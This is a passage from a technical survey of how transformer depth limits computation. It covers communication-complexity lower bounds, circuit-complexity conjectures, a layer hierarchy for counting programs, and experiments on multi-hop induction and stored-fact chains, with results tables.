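3. At the final position, each attention head computes a weighted average over Alice's positions $A$ and Bob's positions $B$. With $s_j$ for the attention score of position $j$ and $v_j$ for its value vector, the result is

$$y = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j} + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j}}.$$

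4. Alice can compute her two sums alone. In a one-layer model, they depend only on her own tokens, their positions and the query, which comes from a question mark that both people know about.
5. She sends Bob these sums for every head, suitably rounded. With $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, this takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Bob adds his own sums, finishes the model's computation and reads off his bit.

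Since Alice must send at least k bits and the text has $n = 2k+1$ tokens,

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The size of a one-layer model therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. This argument doesn't extend to two layers because step 4 fails. A previous-token head in the first layer marks each of Alice's positions with the token Bob put before it, so she needs to know Bob's number to compute the sums for the second layer. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

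### Composing two functions

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses a similar argument for questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, so the model has to look up John's mother in the first list and her profession in the second.

This time there are three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the name John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen, Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession, so she has to send the whole list. With $n$ people and $n$ possible professions there are $n^n$ possible lists, so her message needs $n \log_2 n$ bits.

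Faye's part of each head's average consists of $d+1$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of the head's output. A layer with $H$ heads therefore cannot answer every such question if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

If the left side falls short by $R$ bits, the model gives the wrong answer with probability at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ when the lists and the question are random.

Communication arguments also cover some other tasks that people might use to look for depth gaps. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that one-layer models whose size grows more slowly than the input cannot recognize properly nested brackets, a skill on Nanda's list of behaviours to trace. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) considers one-layer models with a precision of about $\log N$ bits, where $N$ is the input length. It proves that their width times their number of heads must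 grow at least in proportion to $N/\log N$ for them to decide whether a graph is connected, find a shortest path or detect a cycle.

A more recent bound limits only the number of heads. In k-hop induction, the model repeats the induction lookup k times, each time starting from the token it just found. In the string `c d b c a b a`, the final `a` leads to `b`, which leads to `c`, which leads to `d`, so the 3-hop answer is `d`. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only model with k heads cannot do (k+1)-hop induction. Such a model cannot compute whether a list of k+1 bits has an odd number of ones, and the proof turns any such list into a string of 4k+3 tokens whose (k+1)-hop answer shows whether it does. For a model with eight heads, a string of 35 tokens is enough for the proof to apply.

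### A bound for several layers

In a model with several layers, information from the end of a prompt can influence what later layers attend to, so a single message no longer describes the computation. Some bounds avoid this by restricting the model. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) shows that, under an additional assumption, a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer cannot perform induction by matching the last k tokens when k is 4 or more. Without these restrictions, two layers are enough for any k.

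Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound that holds for any fixed number of layers without relying on an unproven conjecture. It applies to decoder-only (GPT-style) models, in which no position can use information from later ones.

Their task is called L-sequential function composition. The prompt contains L lookup tables $z_L, \dots, z_1$, then a starting value $z_0$, and finally a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$. The model has to compute

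$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

and output $i_L$. With two tables, $z_2$ might list every woman's job in every year and $z_1$ everyone's mother. If the starting value is John and the query is 1990, the model has to find out that John's mother is Helen and then look up Helen's job in 1990.

The prompt's order and the query make the task hard. Without the year, the model could take a shortcut. At the entry saying that John's mother is Helen, it could look up Helen's job, because the table of jobs comes earlier in the prompt. It could do this for everyone at once and save a layer. But the year comes after the entry, so the model would have to store Helen's jobs for all years there. The tables are too large for a small model to do this.

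Chen and colleagues prove that a model with L layers, $H$ heads per layer, head size $d$ and precision $p$ cannot do the task if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. With L+1 layers, a constant number of heads is enough, and the head size only has to grow as a power of $\log n$. The extra layer is needed even when there is one table, because the last position must first fetch the starting value and then look it up.

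The proof gives each of the L+2 parts of the prompt to a separate player. Each attention layer is one round of communication, in which a player sends requests to the players with earlier parts of the prompt and receives short replies. After replying, a player forgets the request, because an earlier token cannot store information from a later one.

Chen and colleagues show by induction that the replies contain too little information to determine the answer. After $\ell$ rounds, a large set of possible tables $z_\ell, \dots, z_L$ would still have led to exactly the same replies, and the later parts of the prompt can still vary enough for the chain to reach many different entries. After $L$ rounds, the last player therefore has the same information for two versions of $z_L$ that give different answers to some query, and must give the wrong answer for one of them.

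This argument does not work for encoders, in which every position can read every other one. An encoder can do the same task with a number of layers proportional to $\log L$. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) reuses the communication model for a related task to compare transformers with quantum circuits.

A different approach is needed for facts that a model has stored in its weights, since then the tables aren't in the prompt. For questions that chain k such facts, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, prove that the number of layers must satisfy

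$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

for some sets of relations, where $d$ is the model's width. They assume that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the person the question is about. They consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way for such attention to help, but it is still a restriction that trained models may not obey.

### Bounds that depend on unproven conjectures

Computer scientists have long studied depth in circuits, which are fixed networks of simple gates. Two classes of circuit matter for transformers:

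- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve using gates with at most two inputs and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

In both TC0 and NC1, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

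Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can only solve problems in TC0. Composing permutations is a standard example of a problem that is probably outside TC0. One version is to work out where the first of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of rearrangements.

The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. If the first instruction swaps places 1 and 2 and the second swaps places 2 and 3, the cup that starts in place 1 ends up in place 3. In the opposite order, it ends up in place 2. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. The problem is in TC0 when there are four cups or fewer.

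If TC0 and NC1 are different, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. A number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough, because the model can combine the instructions in pairs. The result distinguishes constant depth from growing depth, but it can't show that a particular list needs four layers instead of three.

Removing the conjecture would be difficult. Chen and colleagues explain that even a modest bound for encoders with several layers would lead to a breakthrough in circuit theory. Their proof avoids this obstacle because it relies on the fact that earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones.

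#### One cycle or two

For k-hop induction, Sanford and colleagues use a different conjecture, about massively parallel computation. In this model, many machines each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. No machine can send or receive more in one round than fits in its memory.

Suppose the input is a list of connections between $N$ points, and the connections form either one large cycle or two cycles of half the size. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so the machines have to trace long stretches of a cycle to distinguish them. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, the number of rounds this takes is at least proportional to $\log N$ when each machine's memory is much smaller than the input.

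Sanford and colleagues connect this to transformers by simulating a transformer on such machines. One group of machines handles the tokens, another computes the attention score for each pair of tokens, and a third passes vectors between the other two and adds up the results. Simulating each layer takes a constant number of rounds. So if a transformer could distinguish the cycles with very few layers, the machines could do it in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

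Sanford and colleagues derive two bounds from this. To decide whether a graph is connected, a transformer needs a number of layers at least proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two connected points. For k-hop induction, it needs a number at least proportional to $\log k$. The second bound applies when k grows as a power of the input length, no faster than its square root, and the width times the number of heads stays below $k^{1-\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. They also construct a model that needs only about $\log_2 k$ layers, which matches the growth rate of the second bound.

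K lookups don't always require k layers. In k-hop induction, the model can work out several parts of the chain in parallel and join them. In Chen and colleagues' task, the query at the end of the prompt prevents this parallel work.

### A strict hierarchy of depths

The bounds above allow a different model for each input length, but a language model uses the same weights for short and long texts. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that each additional layer makes new tasks possible when one fixed set of weights has to handle inputs of every length.

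C-RASP is a small programming language whose main operation counts how many positions up to the current one meet a condition. The condition can itself contain a count, and the depth of a program is the number of counts nested inside each other. Yang and colleagues show that programs of depth k can recognize exactly the same sets of strings as transformers with k layers. The transformers in this result have no position encodings and round every number to a fixed precision, except during the sums inside attention.

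Their tasks use strings of alternating blocks of the letters a and b, starting with a. For example, `aabbba` has three blocks. The set $L_k$ contains all strings with exactly k blocks. A string is in $L_3$ if it contains an a, later a b, and later another a, but doesn't contain a b, later an a, and later another b. Nested counts can check this. The first count finds each b that has an a before it, the next finds each a that has such a b before it, and so on.

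A transformer with k+1 layers can recognize $L_{k+1}$, and Yang and colleagues prove that no transformer with k layers can. The proof removes one level of counting at a time:

1. Draw each string as a path on a grid, with a step to the right for every a and a step up for every b. An innermost comparison, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line.
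2. A large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of these lines crosses. Inside it, the result of every innermost comparison stays the same.
3. Fix the beginning and end of the string so that only the part inside the rectangle can vary. The innermost comparisons are now constants, so the program has one level fewer.
4. Repeat this until one level remains. A program with one level can count the letters in the middle of the string but can't detect their order. For even k, the middle can be some b's followed by some a's, which gives k+1 blocks in total, or the same letters with the a's first, which gives k+3. The program can't distinguish them. For odd k, the letters swap roles.

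Yang and colleagues prove the same kind of hierarchy for transformers with three common position encodings, using a different set of strings. They also mention an earlier hierarchy that assumes each head attends to exactly one position, which is further from how attention works in practice.

#### Testing the hierarchy

To test the prediction, Yang and colleagues trained models with one to ten layers on strings of 201 to 250 letters and evaluated them on strings of up to 400. At every position, the model had to list the symbols that could come next. This is slightly easier than recognizing whole strings, so the theory predicts that $L_k$ needs k−2 layers. A string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position.

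| Task | Layers the theory requires | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_4$ | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| $L_5$ | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| $L_6$ | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| $L_7$ | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| $L_8$ | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| $L_9$ | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| $L_{10}$ | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| $L_{11}$ | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| $L_{12}$ | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The results follow the prediction closely. An accuracy of 75% with too few layers is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees that a shallower model will fail on some strings. The accuracy in the last row is 62% because training didn't find suitable weights for ten layers, although they exist.

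### Comparing the bounds

"Unconditional" in this table means that the proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Such a proof may still cover only a restricted type of model.

| Task | Bound | Assumption or restriction | Unconditional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent function applied $L^2+2$ times | Average error of at least 1/32 with L layers and up to $2^L$ units | ReLU network, large L | Yes |
| Function built for neighbouring depths | Depth k needs a width above $2^d/(2d(k-1))$ | ReLU network, very large inputs | Yes |
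| Induction | One layer needs heads × width × precision proportional to n | None beyond the standard model | Yes |
| Composing two functions on n items | One layer needs $H(d+1)p \ge n\log_2 n$ | None beyond the standard model | Yes |
| (k+1)-hop induction | One layer needs more than k heads | Attention-only model | Yes |
| L-sequential function composition | L layers need $Hdp > n^{2^{-4L}}$ | Decoder-only model | Yes |
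| Chaining k stored facts | $L \ge k/(8pdH)$ | Attention doesn't depend on the person in the question | Yes |
| Composing permutations of five items | No fixed number of layers is enough for every length | TC0 and NC1 differ; limited precision | No |
| k-hop induction | Layers must grow at least with $\log k$ | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture; limited heads and width | No |
| Strings with k+1 blocks | More than k layers | Fixed precision outside attention, no position encodings | Yes |

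### What the bounds leave out

Many of these bounds apply only to very long inputs. For example, a layer in Nanda's toy models has eight heads that each output 64 numbers. Assuming 16 bits of precision, $H(d+1)p$ in the bound of Peng and colleagues is 8,320 bits for one such layer, so the bound begins to apply at about 855 people. The prompt would have to list 855 mothers and 855 professions.

The bound for several layers applies only to far longer prompts. With two layers, the exponent $2^{-4L}$ is 1/256, so even if $Hdp$ were only 2, the prompt would need at least $2^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{77}$. The result shows that depth and width trade off in principle, but it can't explain why a particular two-layer model fails on a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

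The bound for stored facts is also weak at realistic sizes. For a model with GPT-2 Small's width of 768 and 12 heads, again with 16 bits, it requires a second layer only when a question chains more than about 1.2 million facts. Shorter chains may still need several layers, but this theorem doesn't show it.

Most of the bounds also rule out only perfect performance. A shallow model that must fail on at least one input might still be right almost all the time. Peng and colleagues do give a minimum error rate, but it is never more than one in three, and it is about 21% for the layer above with 2,000 people. A lower bound therefore doesn't imply that a depth gap will be visible in ordinary text, where the hard inputs may be rare.

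The limits also apply to a single forward pass. A model that writes out intermediate results can read them back and continue. Chen and colleagues show that a small one-layer model can do their L-step task if it writes out L intermediate steps.

Finally, having enough layers doesn't mean training will find the right weights. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates k permutations given in the input with k hidden ones the model has to learn. When k is a power of two, a transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can represent the solution exactly.

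Learning algorithms that use only approximate averages over the training data are a common theoretical stand-in for gradient descent. If the data contains only full-length problems on $N$ items, either the number of averages such an algorithm queries or the accuracy it needs from them must grow as $N$ to a power proportional to $k$. In practice, the computation or data required therefore grows exponentially with $k$. Adding easier problems to the training data removes this obstacle without adding any layers.

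## Training models of different depths on chains of lookups

Chains of lookups are a convenient way to test whether training finds suitable weights, because researchers can vary the chain length, k, and the model's depth and see which combinations succeed. A model can learn chains much longer than its number of layers when the information is in the prompt, but when the information is stored in the weights, the models studied so far go through the chain roughly one fact at a time.

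### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues define k-hop induction, the repeated induction lookup, by position. With $X_i$ for the token at position $i$, one hop from $i$ leads to

$$\text{find}(i) = \text{the largest } j \le i \text{ for which } X_{j-1} = X_i.$$

This is the position just after the latest earlier copy of the current token. The k-hop answer is the token that the model reaches after applying this rule k times. Their example is the string `baebcabebdea`:

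| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

1. The chain starts from the final `a`, at position 12. The latest earlier `a` is at position 6, so the first hop leads to position 7 and the one-hop answer is `b`.
2. The latest `b` before position 7 is at position 4, so the second hop leads to position 5 and the two-hop answer is `c`. The `b` at position 9 doesn't count because it comes after position 7.
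3. There is no `c` before position 5, so the third hop finds nothing.

The model has to give the answer for every position in the string, not just the last one.

### Doubling the distance

The obvious method uses two layers for the first hop, as in an ordinary induction head, and one more for each further hop, so k hops take k+1 layers.

A faster method uses attention's ability to work on all positions at once. After the second layer, every position stores where its own first hop leads. If position 9's first hop leads to position 8, position 9 can then copy where position 8's first hop leads, which gives it the result of its own second hop. In the next layer, it can attend to the position two hops away and copy that position's two-hop result, which gives it the result of four hops.

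The string `decdbcaba` contains a chain of four hops that starts at its last token. The table shows where each position on the chain points after each layer.

| Position and token | After layer 2 (one hop) | After layer 3 (two hops) | After layer 4 (four hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, `a` | 8, `b` | 6, `c` | 2, `e` |
| 8, `b` | 6, `c` | 4, `d` | nothing |
| 6, `c` | 4, `d` | 2, `e` | nothing |
| 4, `d` | 2, `e` | nothing | nothing |

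In layer 4, position 9 reads from position 6, which already knows that two hops from there lead to position 2. Written as a formula, each layer from the third on computes

$$\text{find}^{2m}(i) = \text{find}^{m}\big(\text{find}^{m}(i)\big),$$

where $\text{find}^m$ means m hops. Sanford and colleagues show that one attention head per layer is enough for this, with a width that doesn't grow with k or with the length of the text. Their theorem gives the number of layers as

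$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2.$$

| Hops (k) | Layers with doubling | Layers with one hop at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 | 6 | 17 |

The formula rounds $\log_2 k$ down, which makes no difference when k is a power of two. For other values of k, the construction in the proof seems to need one more layer than the formula gives. With L layers, it covers at most $2^{L-2}$ hops, so three layers cover two hops and a third hop needs a fourth layer. Rounding up gives the right count for this construction.

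Doubling also works for other searches through information in the prompt. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) consider a model that reads a list of one-way connections between points and has to find a path to a target. For any L of three or more, they construct an L-layer model that can look $1 + 2^{L-3}$ steps ahead when choosing the next point. A four-layer model can look three steps ahead, a five-layer model five, and a six-layer model nine. The construction shows that weights for this search exist, but their proof that training succeeds covers only a two-layer model.

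A recurrent network, which reads the text in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory, cannot use this shortcut efficiently. Sanford and colleagues prove that it needs either k layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the length of the text.

### Which chains the models learned

To see whether training finds the doubling method, Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with two to six layers. Each input had 100 tokens. The first gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16, and the rest were a random string drawn from four symbols, with no symbol appearing twice in a row. They trained the models for 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings at each step. They then tested the models on 100 strings for each number of hops, counting only positions where the chain did not run out.

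| Layers | Parameters | Chains learned with small error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 million | 1 hop |
| 3 | 0.61 million | Up to 2 hops |
| 4 | 0.81 million | Up to 4 hops |
| 5 | 1.01 million | Up to 8 hops |
| 6 | 1.21 million | Up to 16 hops, the longest tested |

The two-layer model got at least 10% of tokens wrong on every chain longer than one hop. The three-layer model stayed within 1% error on one and two hops, but its error rose rapidly on longer chains. Each extra layer doubled the longest chain a model could learn, as the construction predicts. The three-layer model did badly on three hops, which fits rounding the predicted number of layers up to a whole number.

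Width also affected the error. Sanford and colleagues repeated the experiment with twice the width (256 instead of 128) and twice as many heads (eight instead of four). These models had 1.6 to 4.8 million parameters. The error still depended on depth in the same way, but a wider model did about as well as a narrower one with one more layer. Widening the model took many more parameters than adding a layer. The wide four-layer model has 3.2 million, about three times as many as the narrow five-layer model it roughly matches.

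The experiment therefore supports the claim that the shallower models did not learn the task, but leaves open whether they are able to do it. The lower bound for this task applies only when the width times the number of heads is smaller than k, the number of hops. In these models that product is at least 512, and k is at most 16. Sanford and colleagues point out that their width of 128 exceeds the length of the text, so a model may be able to collect much of the text at one position and leave more of the computation to the MLP. The text also uses only four symbols, so the most recent earlier copy of a symbol is usually close by.

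Other experiments confirm that trained models can succeed with fewer layers than the doubling count. Saunshi and colleagues' six-layer model scored 99.6% on chains of 32 lookups, for which doubling takes seven layers. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) also tested chains of 32 lookups, using strings of 256 tokens and four symbols. In the run it reports, looped models clearly beat shallow ordinary ones. On a counting task, more loops did not help the models handle inputs longer than those in training. Repeating layers therefore seems to help with repeated retrieval in particular.

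### What the attention patterns show

Sanford and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their six-layer model with the steps of the construction to see how the model follows the chain, which error rates alone don't show. They started with a single 16-hop input and looked in each layer for a head that attended to the position a fixed number of hops away.

| Layer | Where the construction attends | Closest match in the trained model |
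|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | Previous token |
| 2 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 3 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 4 | 2 hops away | 2 hops away |
| 5 | 4 hops away | 3 hops away |
| 6 | 8 hops away | 8 hops away |

The match is close but not exact, because the fifth layer has a head that attends three hops away where the construction needs four. To check more inputs, the researchers scored each head from 0 to 1 on how well its attention matched a given number of hops, averaged over ten strings. The four-layer model handled four hops as expected. Its second and third layers had heads that attended one hop away, and its fourth layer used the resulting two-hop positions to reach four hops.

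On 16 hops, the same four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong, compared with about 75% for random guessing. One head in the second layer still matched a single hop, but no later head clearly matched any number of hops.

Some heads changed their role with the task. One head in the sixth layer of the deepest model attended one, three, five or seven hops away, depending on how many hops the input required. A researcher who examined that head only on short chains would miss some of what it does.

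Sanford and colleagues did not remove or patch the heads, so the patterns are only correlational evidence that the answer depends on them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests two-hop chains more directly. It removed parts one after another from two trained five-layer models, with accuracies of 93.8% and 90.6%, to find a small set that still did the task. The expected parts remained: a previous-token head, two matching heads in a chain, and a component that turns the result into an answer. In the first model, three further parts raised the accuracy. However, two hops take three layers with either method, so these circuits can't show whether a model would use doubling on longer chains.

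The amount of training data can also change the method a model learns. When Sanford and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 3,000 strings, the models did almost as well as with unlimited new ones. With 1,000 strings, most models overfitted, doing well on the training strings but poorly on new ones. The six-layer model still did much better than the four-layer one on three hops, but it didn't double the number of hops with each layer. Instead, attention heads in its fourth, fifth and sixth layers seemed to make one hop per layer. The four-layer model had such heads in only two layers, and it did relatively well on two hops but badly on three. With little data, the extra layers helped by giving the model room for this slower method.

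### Chains of facts stored in the weights

A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" also requires a chain of lookups, but the prompt doesn't contain the facts. Yao and colleagues trained models from scratch on facts about invented people to find out how well the models learn such chains.

The larger of their two datasets has 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". Each relation links a person to a randomly chosen person in the next group. The training text contained profiles that listed each person's facts individually, and a sample of questions with answers but no intermediate steps. Every question started with someone in the first group. The test questions were new, so the model had to combine facts in ways it had not seen. The smaller dataset has 250 people and 10 relations.

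The main model was GPT-2 Small with a different position encoding, and the researchers trained each setting with three seeds. It learned chains of two, three and four facts, but the number of training questions it needed grew quickly. These are the results for the larger dataset:

| Facts in the chain | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller set |
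|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% (100,000 questions) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% (1,000,000 questions) |

On the smaller dataset, the numbers were 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which fits both datasets, though they tested only three chain lengths. GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers instead of 12, needed training sets of the same sizes on the smaller dataset.

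The number of questions a model needs appears to depend mainly on how many combinations of relations are possible, not on how many facts are in a chain. When every four-fact question used the same first and second relations, 20,000 questions were enough instead of two million. The model still had to combine four facts, but there were only 400 possible sequences of relations instead of 160,000.

#### How many layers the chains needed

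Yao and colleagues also trained models with two to five layers on the smaller dataset, using enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

| Facts in the chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

They conclude that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the length of the chain. If success means more than 90% accuracy, the models needed three, four and five layers, which fits that conclusion. But for the training-set sizes, they counted 80% as success, and by that standard the models needed three, four and four layers, which is also what doubling gives for two, three and four lookups in a prompt. The table shows that longer chains need more depth in these training runs, but the chains are too short to show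 how quickly the required depth grows.

#### Where each fact appears

The better evidence that lookups happen one after another comes from inside the 12-layer model that learned four-fact chains. Yao and colleagues first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify each person along the chain from the residual stream at every layer and token position. Only the last token, a space after "Answer:", consistently contained information about all of these people.

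A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they also patched the stream at that last position, replacing it with the stream from a question in which just one person along the chain was different. They then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first person found had the strongest effect in the first layer. Changing the second had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people had an effect in still deeper layers.

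Patching the residual stream at the fourth relation's word still affected the answer when done at the fourth layer, apparently because the last position hadn't yet read that word. Patching only the MLP outputs at the relation words affected the answer only in the first layer. The later layers don't seem to do further work at those words, so they probably don't combine relations there before the lookup begins.

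The dataset may encourage this order. Every question starts from the first group, so the first lookup always uses a fact about someone in that group, the second uses a fact about someone in the second group, and so on. The model can therefore store each group's facts in the layers that do the corresponding lookup. In ordinary text, the same fact may be the first step of one question and the second step of another.

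### Why stored facts are harder to double

Doubling requires other positions to do part of the work in advance. In the string `decdbcaba`, position 6 computes where its own two hops lead before position 9 needs the result. In a question about Jennifer's instructor's teacher, the instructor might be Robert, but the prompt contains no token for Robert, so no position could look up Robert's teacher while another is still looking up Jennifer's instructor.

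The model could in principle combine the relations instead, storing an answer for each person under a single relation such as "teacher of the instructor of". In the larger dataset, however, each group has 100 people and 20 relations, which makes 2,000 single facts. Covering every pair of relations would require 40,000 stored answers, while looking up one fact after another requires only the 2,000 single facts.

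Some sets of relations have shortcuts. If the people stood in a circle and each relation pointed a fixed number of places around it, the model could add the numbers and make one jump. Yao and colleagues note that some relations may have shortcuts that need few layers. Their lower bound holds only for some sets of relations, so it doesn't rule out a faster method for the random sets in their experiments.

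The task that Wang and colleagues studied, which alternates permutations in the prompt with hidden ones, shows that a model can double stored information if the prompt provides enough positions. The prompt writes out each of its permutations item by item, so there is a token for every item at every step. Their construction works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the token for item $j$ at step $i$ uses the hidden permutation, which is stored in the attention weights, to find the right token in the same step. It copies that token's result, which completes step $i$ for item $j$. All tokens do this at the same time.
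2. In the second layer, each token goes to the next step's token for the item it has just found and reads the result there. It now knows the outcome of two steps.
3. Each further layer doubles the number of steps again.

The prompt has a separate token for every possible intermediate result, unlike a question about Jennifer. This takes a lot of space. With $k$ steps and $N$ items, the prompt has $kN$ tokens and the construction uses a width of $kN(3 + \log_2 k)$. For 16 steps and five items, that is 80 tokens and a width of 560. The construction also lets tokens attend to later ones, which GPT-style models don't allow.

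Stored facts pose a further difficulty because a layer can use only those in its own weights. *DiscoLoop* (2026) explains that the second fact of a chain must be available in the later layers, where the model retrieves the answer. If training has put a fact only in the early layers, the model can use it for the first step but not the second. Looped models should avoid this problem because every repetition of their layers can use the same facts.

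Results for looped models are mixed. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained a six-layer design on three-fact questions modelled on those of Yao and colleagues, with 100,000 and 140,000 training questions. Models with more loops learned faster and performed better. But *DiscoLoop* reports that plain looped models still fail to combine facts on its two-step task, while a modified loop reaches almost perfect accuracy. Evidently, access to the facts at every step is not always enough for a model to learn to combine them.

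### Easy examples and training order

Whether a model with a given number of layers learns a chain can depend on which other examples it sees in training. Wang and colleagues explain why long chains alone are hard to learn from. If a model has found all but one of the hidden permutations and the last is still random, the random permutation sends the chain to the wrong item, and the final answer is right no more often than by chance. Training therefore provides almost no signal that the model is close.

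Shorter chains provide this signal. Wang and colleagues prove that a model can learn the task by training on chains of one step, then two, then four, and so on up to $k$. In each stage, one more layer learns to double the distance. The number of examples per stage then grows only as $k^4N^6$, apart from logarithmic factors.

They prove that mixing all the chain lengths from the start also works. At first, attention is uniform in every layer. The second layer can't learn to combine one-step results until the first layer produces them, so its gradient starts close to zero, and the same applies to the layers above. The layers therefore learn one after another, even though the examples aren't sorted by length. The proofs use simplified training, with some weights fixed in advance and a separate output layer for each chain length.

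Their experiments included a less artificial model, with MLPs and learned embeddings. It learned the four-step task when trained on 100,000 examples of one-step, two-step and four-step problems, but an otherwise similar model trained only on four-step problems did not. The same concern applies to the k-hop experiment, where every model trained on all lengths from 0 to 16. Wang and colleagues report that Sanford and colleagues found the task hard to learn without shorter chains in the training data.

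The order of the training questions mattered much more for stored facts. Yao and colleagues compared three ways of training on four-fact questions from the larger dataset: using those questions alone, mixing in 32,000 two-fact and 100,000 three-fact questions throughout, or introducing the same questions in order of difficulty.

| Four-fact training questions | Four-fact questions only | Mixed with easier ones | Easier ones first |
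|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 36.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on easier questions first cut the total from two million to 232,000. Mixing them in with the harder ones hardly helped here, although it did help on the smaller dataset. A shortage of easy examples probably doesn't explain this, because easy examples made up more than half of the mixture that had 100,000 four-fact questions. The proof by Wang and colleagues evidently doesn't apply to this setting.

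Patching during training showed that when the model trained only on four-fact questions, the layers that find the first three people became important at about the same time, around step 17,000. When it instead started with easier questions, the first lookup appeared in the first stage, and each later stage added another to the existing ones.

All these models had 12 layers. One scored 6.3% after a million four-fact questions, but it had enough layers, because the same design reached 100% with a better order of training. Someone who had trained only on the hardest questions could easily have blamed the low score on too few layers.

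### Choosing chain lengths for a depth comparison

The number of layers a task needs depends on the model's method as well as the number of hops. A depth comparison should therefore use chain lengths at which the possible methods need different numbers of layers. Three hops in a prompt take four layers whether the model follows one hop at a time or repeatedly doubles the number it has followed. Eight hops take five layers with doubling and nine without, so eight-hop chains are much better for telling the methods apart.

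If each extra layer doubles the number of hops a model can follow, a model with L+1 layers should outperform one with L layers on chains of $2^{L-2}+1$ to $2^{L-1}$ hops. For Nanda's question about three and four layers, these are chains of three and four hops. Both models should manage two hops, and both may fail at five. For five and six layers, the range is 9 to 16 hops, so testing only up to eight would show no difference.

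The training data should include shorter chains, and if the shallower model fails, it is worth retraining with the easy examples first and with a greater width. For stored facts, the number of relations should stay the same at every depth, because it strongly affects how much data the model needs. When a model succeeds, its attention patterns can suggest which method it uses. A head that attends directly to a position four or eight hops away suggests doubling, while several layers that each move one hop suggest that the model may be using more depth than the task requires.

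## Locating the steps of two-step recall in pretrained models

Training a shallower version of a large pretrained model for comparison is usually too expensive, so researchers study how the model uses its depth by looking for the layers where each step of a task happens. The best-studied task is answering a question that chains two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The obvious way to reach Austin is to recall that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The prompt never mentions Texas, so the model has to take both facts from its weights.

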